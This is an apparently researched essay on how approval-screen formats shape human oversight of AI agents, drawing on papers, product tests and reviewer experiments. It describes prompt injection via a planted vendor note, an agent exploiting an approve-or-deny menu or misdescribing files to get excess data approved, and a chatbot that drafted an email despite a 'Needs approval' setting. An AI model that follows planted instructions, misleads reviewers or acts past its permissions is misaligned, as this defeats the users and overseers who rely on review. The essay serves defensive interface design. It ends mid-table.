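# How the design of review interfaces shapes what human overseers of AI can decide

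## What reviewers are asked to decide, and in what form

In human oversight of AI, a person judges what an AI system produces or proposes before it takes effect. This person, the reviewer, can approve, change or stop the output or action. A reviewer might be a radiologist reading a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, a moderator looking at posts that a classifier has flagged, or a programmer deciding whether to let an AI agent run a command. The programmer's case has become common because companies now sell AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools. Agents can search an inbox, write files or send messages on a user's behalf. As a safeguard, they usually ask a person for approval before taking an action with outside consequences.

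A designer decides beforehand what the reviewer sees and how they can answer, which may be with two buttons, a set of fields or a text box. The reviewer often has little other information. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, often understood only the part of an agent's behaviour they could observe, so permission requests became a key opportunity to shape what it did.

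### One request in three formats

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses an office task to motivate an experiment on approval screens. An agent must reconcile supplier invoices and report the result to an outside auditor, under one restriction from its user, "summary totals only". Partway through, it reads a note from a vendor in which someone has planted instructions. The agent treats these instructions as commands, which is known as prompt injection, and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to email the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to use email and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the raw rows would break the user's restriction.

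A menu is a response format with a fixed list of options. The smallest menu is approve or deny, which lets the reviewer allow the email or stop it. Stopping it is right, but "deny" doesn't show the agent whether the problem is the attachment, the recipient or the timing, so the agent may resubmit the same rows under another file name. A longer menu might add "deny and end the task" or "always allow email to this recipient", but that helps only if the designer foresaw what the reviewer would want to say.

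A structured form has several defined fields, such as ratings, required reasons or corrected values. For the same request, it might show the recipient and attachment as editable fields, with a list of reasons underneath. The reviewer can replace report.csv with a file of totals, tick "contains data outside the request" and send the corrected email in one step. If the reviewer also suspects that the vendor's note caused the problem, but the form has no field for that, the suspicion goes unrecorded.

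With free-form feedback, the reviewer answers in their own words or edits the output without restriction. They could write, "Send the total per supplier. The rows should never have been in there, so find the step that added them, and ignore any instructions in the vendor's note." This message contains a correction, a diagnosis and a rule for later. But the reviewer has to think of all this and type it, and could instead just type "ok". The agent also has to interpret the message correctly.

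*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a work on when an agent should act, ask or refuse, shows how much detail a person can put into a few sentences of permission. The user pre-approves giving a colleague, Emma, read access to a handoff checklist, but wants to confirm sharing any other file or granting a higher level of access. A public link to the customer handoff file must have a particular password and expire on June 30, 2026. The agent must not share a file on customer disputes, even if someone includes it in the handoff request, because its data fall outside the handoff's scope. When the agent later proposes a public link with no password or expiry date, the case goes back to a person. A menu of "allow", "ask" and "never" could record almost none of this. A form with fields for file, access level, password and date could record most of it, but probably not the reason for excluding the dispute file.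 That reason would help in deciding whether to share a file that nobody had thought to list.

### What the screen shows and what the answer carries

Menus, forms and text boxes don't help a reviewer who doesn't know that report.csv contains raw rows. They will press "approve", leave the form's fields alone, or type "looks fine". These formats differ in how the reviewer's answer is sent back to the system, not in the information shown to the reviewer. A designer can improve either one without improving the other.

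A conventional approval prompt shows roughly what the agent is about to do. It leaves out the user's original restriction and the file's history, the two facts that make the email wrong. A full log of the agent's steps contains both, but the reviewer has to work out which of perhaps a dozen entries are relevant to the attachment. Hossain and colleagues argue that the screen should show the restriction word for word, along with the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, with links to the evidence.

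They also want the screen to show the action as a trusted recorder captured it, not as the agent paraphrases it. In the report.csv case, an agent that has followed a planted instruction may also write the sentence on the approval screen, and one would expect it to write "send the summary report to the auditor." The action can also change after review, so they recommend a second check if the recipient or attachment no longer matches what the reviewer saw.

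A review interface can also fail after the reviewer has reached the right judgment. It may give them no way to express that judgment, as with the suspicion about the vendor's note, or the software may mishandle what they express.

### Three yardsticks

The most obvious test of an interface is whether reviewers catch errors, and measuring this takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs or actions that reviewers refuse or correct. The false refusal rate is the share of good ones that they refuse or wrongly change. Suppose an agent asks to send 100 files, and 10 of those requests break the user's instructions. A reviewer who stops 7 of the 10 has a catch rate of 70%. If they also block 9 of the 90 proper requests, their false refusal rate is 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who denies every request has a catch rate of 100% but makes the agent useless.

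For this reason, Hossain and colleagues report unsafe and legitimate approvals side by side. Yan (2026) does much the same in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which compares permission designs by both the share of out-of-bounds actions each blocked and the share of required actions each let through.

Reviewers can miss errors through rubber-stamping or automation bias. Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal, and it is hard to infer from approval rates. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but most of those prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. For example,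 a reviewer shows automation bias if they have the full log open, including the entry where the agent selected raw rows, but approve the email because the agent described the file as a summary. That reviewer may have looked carefully, so an interface that only slows reviewers down might not help.

The next criterion is expressiveness, the number of different judgments a response format lets the reviewer convey. For report.csv, a two-button menu allows two. A form allows as many as there are ways to fill in its fields, and free text has no practical limit. More expressiveness is not always better, because every extra field takes attention and a judgment the system cannot act on does little good.

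An interface also has to work when someone is trying to get a bad action approved. That could be the person who planted instructions in the vendor's note, or the agent, if it misdescribes what it has done. Planted text can affect what the reviewer reads, and a reviewer who pastes a paragraph of the note into the feedback box to complain about it sends the agent the planted instructions again. Pressing "deny" doesn't carry that risk, so the least expressive format has an advantage here.

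How well reviewers do all of these depends partly on choice architecture, which is how the options, order, defaults and effort involved in a choice are arranged in ways that affect what people choose. In one condition of Yan's study, people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. "Ask" blocks nothing and only postpones the decision, but it sits between the other two options and can look like the cautious compromise. A default is a value already filled in, or the outcome if the reviewer changes nothing. If the form for the auditor's email opens with "report.csv" already in the attachment field, a hurried reviewer who leaves it there sends the raw rows.

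### Formats on offer in 2026

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Permission is slightly broader than review because it includes rules a user sets in advance as well as answers given when the agent pauses, but the same formats are used for both. The counts below come from the paper's classification of what users can supply.

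| What the user can supply | Proposed systems (of 21) | Commercial agents (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 | ChatGPT agent mode |
| A choice from fixed options (multiple selection) | 5 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT chat mode |
| Security labels on data | 3 | none |
| Structured rules | 2 | none |
| Natural language | 6 | none |
| Arbitrary code | 1 | none |

The middle column adds up to 22 because one system offers two formats. Multiple selection corresponds to a menu, structured rules to a form, and natural language to free-form feedback. Security labels mark data as private or public so that the software can block forbidden flows between the two. Arbitrary code goes further than any format in the report.csv example because users can write their own program as the policy. AgentSpec is the only system that offers this format.

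Researchers have turned to natural language partly because it avoids the limits of a menu and spares users from learning a rule language. Software still has to translate the user's sentence into a rule it can enforce, and four of the six natural-language systems use an AI model to do this. If the model mistranslates, the user gets a rule they never meant. *AC4A* (2026) by Reshabh Sharma and Dan Grossman, the system with two formats, addresses this by combining free text with a form. Users can build a permission by picking a type of resource, filling in values and choosing an action. They can also describe the permission in plain language and have a model draft the formal version, which they can inspect and change before adding it.

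The range is much narrower in the commercial column, where all four products that gave users any say offered a menu. Michael and Roesner found that these products tended towards the extremes of either frequent prompts or automated review that gave users little control. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and freely opened Gmail. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a clearly marked switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session at once.

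Their most awkward finding was that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the user had selected "Needs approval" for that permission. The other options were "Always allow" and "Blocked". The browser's log showed the call tagged as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times across June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unapproved draft is a minor matter, but the user had no other setting that would make Claude ask first.

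These were outside tests of closed products, so the internal rules remain partly guesswork, and the products have since changed. From August 14, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it announced the same for most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic says a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can switch back, and the company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who keep the default are prompted less often and see mainly the cases that the classifier stopped.

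### Changing the action instead of only approving it

Developers who build their own agents can give reviewers more choices. Many use software from the company LangChain, whose *Human-in-the-loop* documents four ways a reviewer can answer a paused action: approve it as proposed, edit its parameters, reject it with an explanation, or respond with a message that stands in for the tool's result. With "edit", the reviewer of the auditor's email could change the attachment and let the corrected email go out. In the mode that LangChain recommends for new agents, however, the reviewer must keep the same tool and fill in parameters of the kind it accepts, so "recompute the totals first" still has to go into a rejection message.

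The developer decides which of the four answers a reviewer can give for each tool. In LangChain's example, a reviewer may edit a file before the agent writes it, but may only approve or reject a database command. A reviewer who spots a wrong date in an otherwise sensible deletion command has to reject the whole command and hope the agent's next attempt is better.

A reviewer's answer also affects what the model is told about the call. After an edit, the model's record still shows the original call, so LangChain by default adds a note that a human replaced it on purpose, with the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." The documentation still advises small edits, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. The software treats a message sent under "respond" as a successful result. If a reviewer types "no, don't send that" there, the agent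 receives those words as if the email tool had run and returned them. LangChain therefore warns developers not to use "respond" for refusals.

Platforms also differ in where they pause for approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes holding a longer piece of work until a person approves it, as well as approving a single call to an outside service before model-written code makes it. A reviewer of the whole invoice job might be shown the words "summary totals only", which a reviewer of the single call may never see. Unless the developer writes a better prompt, LangChain's standard one consists of the tool's name and its parameters. For the auditor's email, the reviewer would see an address and "report.csv", with an option to edit but nothing on the screen to suggest using it.

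## Theory: what an answer can express, who sets the options, and what can pass through the channel

A reviewer who presses "deny" on the auditor's email tells the agent that something is wrong, but not what. Theory can help quantify the missing information and analyze what follows when the agent also writes the proposal. Most of the relevant models were developed for subjects such as telephone engineering, school-budget votes and the economics of firms, so applying them to AI review is an extrapolation. Their results depend on assumptions about how people choose, so they are good for explaining why an interface would fail but bad for predicting how often it will, especially when the reviewer is in a hurry.

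### How much an answer can carry

Engineers measure the capacity of an answer in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A menu of k options carries at most log₂(k) bits, which is the number of times one can halve k before reaching 1. An approve-or-deny choice carries at most 1 bit, and a menu of four options carries at most 2. A form with five fields of four options each allows 4⁵ = 1,024 different answers, so it carries at most 10 bits.

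The information in free text has to be estimated, because English is partly predictable and a letter that the reader could have guessed adds little. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated it by asking a person to guess an unfamiliar text one character at a time. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right on the first try. Given the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 samples. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries on the order of one bit per letter. He put the average word at 4.5 letters, so a 50-word comment is about 275 characters long, including spaces, and carries very roughly 300 bits.

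*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a similar estimate. It used a language model as the guesser and found 2.56 nats per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits and a token here is three or four characters, so this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, or 250 to 340 bits for the comment. The figure depends on the kind of text. A comment full of file names and amounts would carry more per character than literary prose, and "looks fine to me" would carry much less.

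Answers carry as much information as a menu allows only if reviewers use all the options equally often. If reviewers approve 95 of every 100 prompts, an answer carries only about 0.29 bits on average, because most answers are predictable. A system learning from those answers gets very little from each one, however careful the reviewers were.

Asking several questions can make up for narrow answers, but only if they are the right questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can single out one of 1,024 possible versions of the auditor's email if each question rules out half of the remaining versions. An approval prompt covers only one version at a time, so if all 1,024 were equally likely, the agent would need about 500 proposals on average to hit the right one. Real agents guess far better than that, but they still have to guess when a refusal comes without a reason.

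An answer's usefulness depends on its content as well as its capacity. Someone who types 275 random letters and spaces sends about 1,300 bits, more than four times as much as the English comment, but communicates nothing. One bit is enough if it stops the raw rows from being sent. A 10-bit form is useless for the auditor's email if its five fields cover tone, length, language, layout and urgency, because the reviewer still can't say that the attachment is wrong. And if the software reduces a 50-word comment to "approved" or "not approved" before passing it on, the agent receives only 1 bit.

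### Who writes the options

Two menus with the same number of options can lead to very different outcomes, depending on who wrote them. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local budget votes in which officials propose an amount and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a level already set by law. Romer and Rosenthal call the official with the monopoly on proposals the agenda setter, and assume the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. Their typical setter is a school superintendent, who may be motivated by a sincere belief that the schools need the money rather than by greed.

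An approval prompt has the same structure with a single voter. Suppose an agent can share anything from 0 to 10 units of data with the auditor. The reviewer thinks 4 units is right and dislikes excess and shortfall equally. If the reviewer refuses a proposal, the agent shares 0 units. The agent's objective favours 10, perhaps because its training rewarded complete reports. If it proposes 10, the reviewer compares an excess of 6 with a shortfall of 4 and refuses. If it proposes 7.9, the excess is only 3.9 and the reviewer accepts. The agent can therefore get approval for just under 8 units, which leaves the reviewer barely better off than if nothing were shared, even with a veto and sensible use of it.

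| What the reviewer can do | Units shared |
| --- | --- |
| Approve or deny, where refusal means 0 | just under 8 |
| Choose from the agent's own menu of 7.9, 9, 10 or deny | 7.9 |
| Choose from a menu by someone else that includes 4 | 4 |
| Type a number into an edit field | 4 |
| Approve or deny, where refusal means 3 | just under 5 |

The agent's menu has twice the capacity of approve or deny but leaves the reviewer no better off. An edit field ends the agent's control over the options, and so does a designer's menu that includes 4, the reviewer's preferred value. But the designer's menu is only as good as the designer's guess about what the reviewer will want. If it offered only 1, 7 and 10, the reviewer would have to settle for 1 or 7.

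In the last row of the table, refusal still lets 3 units through, and the reviewer gets a result much closer to 4 because they lose little by rejecting the agent's proposal. Romer and Rosenthal found the same for voters, most of whom may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking. They write of the setter's power, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat." If pressing "deny" ended the whole invoice job, and the reviewer minded that as much as being 6 units off target, they would accept nearly 10. What happens after a refusal is therefore part of the interface. A "deny" button that sends the supplier totals and withholds everything else would give the reviewer much more power than one that discards the afternoon's work.

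Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test with school budgets in Oregon, where the fallback amount depended on what a district had spent in 1916. They predicted that, other things being equal, current spending would be higher in districts with a low 1916 base. The 1978 paper has no data on this, so its case for the model rests on logic.

That logic assumes one vote, complete certainty and a setter who knows the voters' preferences. Relaxing these assumptions can help or hurt the reviewer. An agent that can't tell whether the reviewer's limit is 6 or 8 does better to ask for 6, which always passes, than for 8, which passes half the time and so yields 4 on average. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extends the model to uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. Repetition matters a lot for software, because an agent that can resubmit without penalty doesn't need to know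 the limit. It can propose 10, then 9, then 7.9, and stop when the reviewer accepts. A patient reviewer who anticipated this could hold out for 4, but a reviewer with forty other prompts waiting probably won't.

The hurried reviewer also violates the assumption that voters know what they are voting on. If the screen describes 10 units as "a summary", the reviewer may believe they are approving 4. The limit of 8 holds only for someone who knows what they want and what the proposal contains.

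It is also unclear how often an agent's objective favours 10. Many bad proposals are probably mistakes that are too small as often as too large, and an approve-or-deny choice handles those clumsily but without a steady bias. The model fits best when something pushes proposals consistently in one direction. This could be a reward for finishing tasks, or an instruction planted in a vendor's note, in which case the attacker is the agenda setter.

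### When approving unread makes sense

A reviewer who doesn't know what a proposal contains can have a veto but little control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out what various projects would yield, and the subordinate recommends one. If the boss has found out for herself, she picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves the recommendation, since any project she picked blindly could be worse. In that case the subordinate has real authority, even though the boss keeps formal authority.

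Suppose the best possible action is worth 100 to a reviewer, and the agent's proposals are worth 90 on average because its aims mostly match the reviewer's. Approving everything unread yields 90, while checking everything yields 100 minus the value of the time it takes, so checking is better only if that time is worth less than 10. Aghion and Tirole call the ratio of 90 to 100 the congruence between the two parties. If the agent always has a proposal ready, checking can add at most (1 − congruence) × the value at stake. As agents get better, this amount shrinks, and approving proposals unread becomes the sensible policy for reviewers who have to spend their own time checking.

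Overload and urgency have the same effect. A boss with many subordinates has to divide her attention among them, so she endorses more projects that she would have rejected on inspection. When the model includes a deadline, investigation delays the project, so she looks only briefly when time is short and not at all if congruence is high enough. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A reviewer who first hears of the invoice job when the email prompt appears is in much the same position.

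The argument depends on the stakes, because Aghion and Tirole assume that an unwanted project is no worse for the boss than no project. Leaking a customer's data is clearly worse than sending no email. Suppose nine emails in ten are worth 100 each and the tenth does 2,000 worth of damage. Approving all ten unread then gives 900 − 2,000 = −1,100, so refusing all ten would be better. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if some projects are harmful and the subordinate's evidence is verifiable, the boss can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful ones. For an approval screen, that would mean sending no email to the reviewer until the software has attached proof of what the file contains.

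Aghion and Tirole also give a reason for bosses to check less, which doesn't carry over well to AI agents. Human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if the boss is likely to overrule them, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with a somewhat overloaded boss. There is no obvious reason why a coding agent would work less hard because someone reads its commands. An employer who leaves reviewers overloaded therefore gives up control without getting more effort from the agent.

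A further result is that the subordinate may gain from sharing information that helps the boss investigate if their aims are close, because she may find a project that suits them both when he has found none. If their aims are far apart, he does better to keep quiet and get his own way. Applied to AI, this means that an agent has the least reason to write a helpful approval screen when its goal differs from the reviewer's, which is when the reviewer needs one. This supports Hossain and colleagues' argument for showing the action as a trusted recorder captured it.

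Aghion and Tirole's model describes a hurried reviewer's behaviour correctly, but probably for the wrong reason. The boss in the model knows the congruence and the stakes and works out how much checking is worthwhile. A tired reviewer more likely judges by the last hundred prompts, all of them harmless. The model also treats congruence as fixed, but a planted instruction can change it between one prompt and the next, and the previous hundred prompts would show no sign of the change.

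### What a choice reveals

Developers may also use reviewers' answers as evidence of what people want, either to train a model or to guide an agent's next proposal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for reading such evidence. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has written the options down. In simplified notation, the probability that a person chooses option c from a set C is:

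P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

Here r(c) is how much the person values what the system would do under option c, and β is how reliably they pick the better option. A system that observes the choice can infer r from it using Bayes' rule. Because the sum includes every option offered, how strongly an answer counts as evidence about r depends on the other options on the menu.

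The data-sharing example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to the reviewer's ideal being 4 units or 8. It proposes 7.9 units, the reviewer approves, and β is 1. A reviewer who wants 8 would almost certainly approve. A reviewer who wants 4 would approve about 52% of the time, because for them 7.9 is slightly better than 0. The approval should raise the probability the system assigns to 8 from 50% to only about 66%. If the reviewer instead typed 4 into an edit field that takes whole numbers from 0 to 10, the system could assign a probability of about 98% to 4 being the ideal.

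Treating the approval as a free choice is a serious mistake. A system that assumed the reviewer had picked 8 from the whole range would assign a 98% probability to 8 being what they wanted. It would then propose 8 next time, treating a result of the agenda setter's advantage as the reviewer's own preference.

A person's choice among options also reveals nothing about the features those options share. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal, their choice may show that they want the robot to avoid the rug, but not whether they care about the goal. Likewise, if a menu offers three recipients for the same attachment, the overseer's choice can't show that the attachment is the problem.

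Refusals fit the same scheme. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between the robot carrying on and staying where it is. "Deny" on the auditor's email would then mean only that the reviewer prefers no email to this one. When people answer in words, the meaning depends more on what they could have said instead. Someone who tells a robot not to go into the water hasn't asked it to stand still, because they could have said that. Likewise, a reviewer who writes "don't send the rows" hasn't asked the agent to abandon the report.

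Ratings are hard to interpret because they can depend on what the reviewer expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A "4 out of 5" on a review form might therefore mean "better than I expected", and the same output could get a 3 once the reviewer expects more.

The method can also help decide when to use each format. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated environments, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, when the system knew little, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning. A demonstration is close to a free edit and a comparison is a two-option menu, so a designer might offer edit fields for unfamiliar tasks and menus for routine ones. This is a guess based on simulations in which the human followed the formula.

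Jeon and colleagues' formula describes a hurried reviewer poorly. It treats carelessness as noise, so every option becomes equally likely as β falls towards zero. Under this assumption, a careless person choosing between approve and deny would deny half the time. In practice, carelessness at an approval prompt looks more like a bias towards approving everything. A system using the formula might therefore treat a run of habitual approvals as confident judgments.

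The inference would also go wrong if the reviewer never noticed the edit field, because the reviewer would then have been choosing from fewer options than the screen showed. Jeon and colleagues accept that a wrong option set leads to worse inferences. They also warn that a system with a wrong model of the human may end up with a worse objective than a designer could have written by hand.

### Why a fixed option cannot carry a planted instruction

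More capacity mostly helps in expressing a judgment, but it can be a security liability because of how language models handle text. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) traces prompt injection to the lack of separation between instructions and data. An ordinary computer can mark part of its memory as data that the processor must never run as code. A language model's next action depends on everything in its context, including the user's request and whatever its tools have returned. If a vendor's note contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model's design doesn't guarantee that it will treat the sentence only as data.

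A reviewer who objects to the auditor's email by ticking "contains data outside the request" sends the agent words that the designer wrote before the vendor's note existed. Whoever wrote the note can influence which box the reviewer ticks, but can't change the wording of the boxes. If the reviewer instead pastes part of the note into a comment, the agent receives the vendor's words in a message from someone it is supposed to obey. Any other form field that accepts arbitrary text can carry the vendor's words in the same way.

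Researchers have built defences on this difference, though for messages between models rather than answers from people. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes pairing a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, with a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass along the quarantined model's results without reading them. This stops planted text from choosing the agent's actions, but it also means the privileged model can't base any decision on what the text contains.

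*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that isolation slightly by letting the quarantined model report back by, in effect, filling in a structured form. The model can enter only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted, none of which can express a command. The design also caps the length of any list, so that nobody can smuggle text through as a long series of values.

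They tried this on three agents. For the shopping agent, the quarantined model turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. That is about 7 bits per review. The calendar agent received proposed meeting times from a fixed list of slots. The bug-fixing agent received a category of bug, the expected scope of the fix and the locations of suspicious code.

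| Agent | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence | Attacks successful without defence | Attacks successful with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, and the tests mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly. The completion rate with the defence is more informative. For shopping and scheduling, a few well-chosen fields held what the agent needed, so the restriction did not reduce completion. For bug fixing, completion fell by 23 percentage points, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of ordinary-language context in real bug reports. They also needed considerable trial and error to arrive at the form. Review forms will probably show a similar pattern, with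 little loss where the useful judgments are few and known in advance, and a large loss where the reviewer has to explain something.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ties this kind of protection to capacity. Its system, FIDES, ranks data types by how much information they can hold, from true-or-false values up through lists of options to free text. If a model reads an untrusted document and returns a yes or no, the document's influence on what happens next is at most 1 bit. A developer can accept that 1 bit even before an important action, while rejecting free text from the same document.

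*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of the same problem, likewise lets an agent treat an email's category as trusted once software has mapped it to a small set of known tags. In its example, the risk of doing this depends on the scenario. That seems right, because a wrong tag on a reply is harmless but a wrong yes to a payment could be expensive, even though both fit in a bit or two.

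Applying this to a reviewer's answer is a fairly safe inference, because the agent is no better at telling instructions from data when the text arrives through a person. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model store text that the user can read but the privileged model can't. As a similar compromise, a review form could send the ticked reason to the agent and keep the written comment for human colleagues. The agent wouldn't see the reviewer's explanation, but anyone who later audits the decision would.

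### Narrowing what the reviewer sees

Planted text can work on people as well as on models. Alignment researchers discussed this problem in 2018 under the heading of low-bandwidth oversight, while debating a proposal by Paul Christiano. In his proposal, many copies of an overseer, human or trained to imitate one, each handle a small piece of a large task. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers whether some message, such as a very clever argument, could turn a well-meaning overseer against the task. Using ten copies of the overseer would not help, because the same argument would work on all of them.

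He proposed keeping the messages simple enough that people can search for the dangerous ones in advance. One person who writes a test message every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He thought a team that made some effort to favour the most likely attacks could check the equivalent of 100 million random messages. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ messages to contain no attack and quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but he wasn't sure where in between the danger would begin.

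In bits, those two figures are about 27 and 100. The five-field form from earlier, at 10 bits, is far below both, and the 50-word comment is far above both. At one bit per character, 27 bits is a phrase of about five words. This conversion is rough, and the numbers were Christiano's intuitions about a careful, well-briefed overseer. A hurried reviewer might fall for something much simpler.

Christiano accepts that overseers who see only small pieces would lose some abilities. He gives the example of translation, where no translator would get to look at a whole sentence. Similarly, someone who reviews an agent's work by seeing one cell of report.csv at a time is hard to manipulate, but can't notice that the file as a whole breaks the rule "summary totals only". A human reviewer also adds little when the questions are very narrow. If the possible inputs are few enough to test every one, a developer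 can record the right answer to each and let software look it up. Human review is most useful where the reviewer has to see more than a narrow channel allows, which means some exposure to persuasive text.

### What narrow answers leave open

Fixed options protect the agent from the wording of an answer, but the reviewer can still be misled by what's on the screen. If the agent labels the raw rows "summary report" and the reviewer believes it, a valid "approve" will authorize the wrong content. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their guarantee, since an attacker can still get the quarantined model to report something false in the permitted fields. The two-model arrangement has a related gap. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives the example of an agent that emails calendar data to a colleague. Planted text in the calendar can't add an action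 to the plan, but it can change the contents of the email. A reviewer whose approve-or-deny prompt shows only the recipient wouldn't see that change.

The protection also depends on who wrote the options. Jacob and colleagues can trust a choice from a list because the designer vetted every entry before any untrusted text arrived. Some interfaces let the agent draft the options during the task to fit the situation. But if the agent has already read the vendor's note, the labels may repeat the note's wording, and the reviewer's click sends that wording back as an approved answer. Even if the wording is harmless, all of the options may be bad, as on the agent's menu of 7.9, 9 and 10. A designer can address both problems by setting part of the menu in advance, including at least one option that leads to a safe and useful result.

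A standing choice such as "always allow email to this recipient" is the clearest case of a small answer with large effects. On a four-option menu it takes 2 bits, like any other choice, but it may approve two hundred later emails whose contents nobody has seen yet. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewer has handed over formal authority as well as real authority, which they find reasonable when the decision matters little to the boss and she can trust the subordinate. Reading files in a test folder would usually meet both conditions.

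They also consider a boss who lets the subordinate act first but can step in afterwards at some cost. Standing permission with later inspection of the log works like this for reversible actions, but not for sending an email that the auditor has already opened.

Rules attached to the data can cover part of what a standing permission leaves open. FIDES can label each piece of data with the people who may read it, and block an email if any recipient isn't on the list. If the label on the raw invoice rows excludes the auditor, FIDES would block an email sending them to the auditor, even if the user had chosen "always allow email to this recipient". But anything computed from the data inherits its label. The supplier totals come from the same rows, so FIDES would also block the report the user asked for. Unless the user has decided in advance that the totals are safe to release although the rows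 are not, a reviewer has to make that decision when prompted.

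## Experiments on approve-or-deny prompts

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss approves proposals unread when most of them are good and checking takes time. An experiment can measure how often reviewers do this, because the researchers plant the bad requests and know which ones a reviewer should have refused. But the researchers also decide how common the bad requests are and what happens if a reviewer approves one, and both choices can greatly change the result.

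### One dangerous command in a long session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it had hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

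Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused just 6 of the 116 it let through.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. If people who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, some of the drop would reflect a larger share of fast clickers in the long sessions. Randomizing when the command appeared would rule this out.

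The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A command that wipes a folder in a throwaway environment does little harm to the person who approves it, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, approving unread is the best choice when little is at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated are probably more careful than usual. This experiment cannot show which effect was larger.

Anthropic also didn't report the false refusal rate. Testers who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have had the same catch rate as testers who read every command but objected only to the worst. The experiment tried only one kind of prompt, so it can't show whether a better screen would have helped.

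Anthropic published these figures in an article that argued for replacing the prompts with automated review, so it had an interest in reporting a low catch rate. The result is still hard to dismiss, because even if the testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own projects, they would still have approved most of them.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues compared several screens and measured both kinds of error, though with far fewer people. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice trials, each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them malicious, giving 960 decisions in total. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or procurement, and each came at the end of a workflow of up to 12 steps.

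The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The action-grounded prompt added the exact arguments of the call, such as the recipient and the attachment. The chronological log added the user's original restriction and a full list of earlier events.

The last screen, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log, rearranged as they recommend. A statement just above the buttons connected the file's history to the pending action. For the auditor's email, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor. The screen didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with "summary totals only".

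| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
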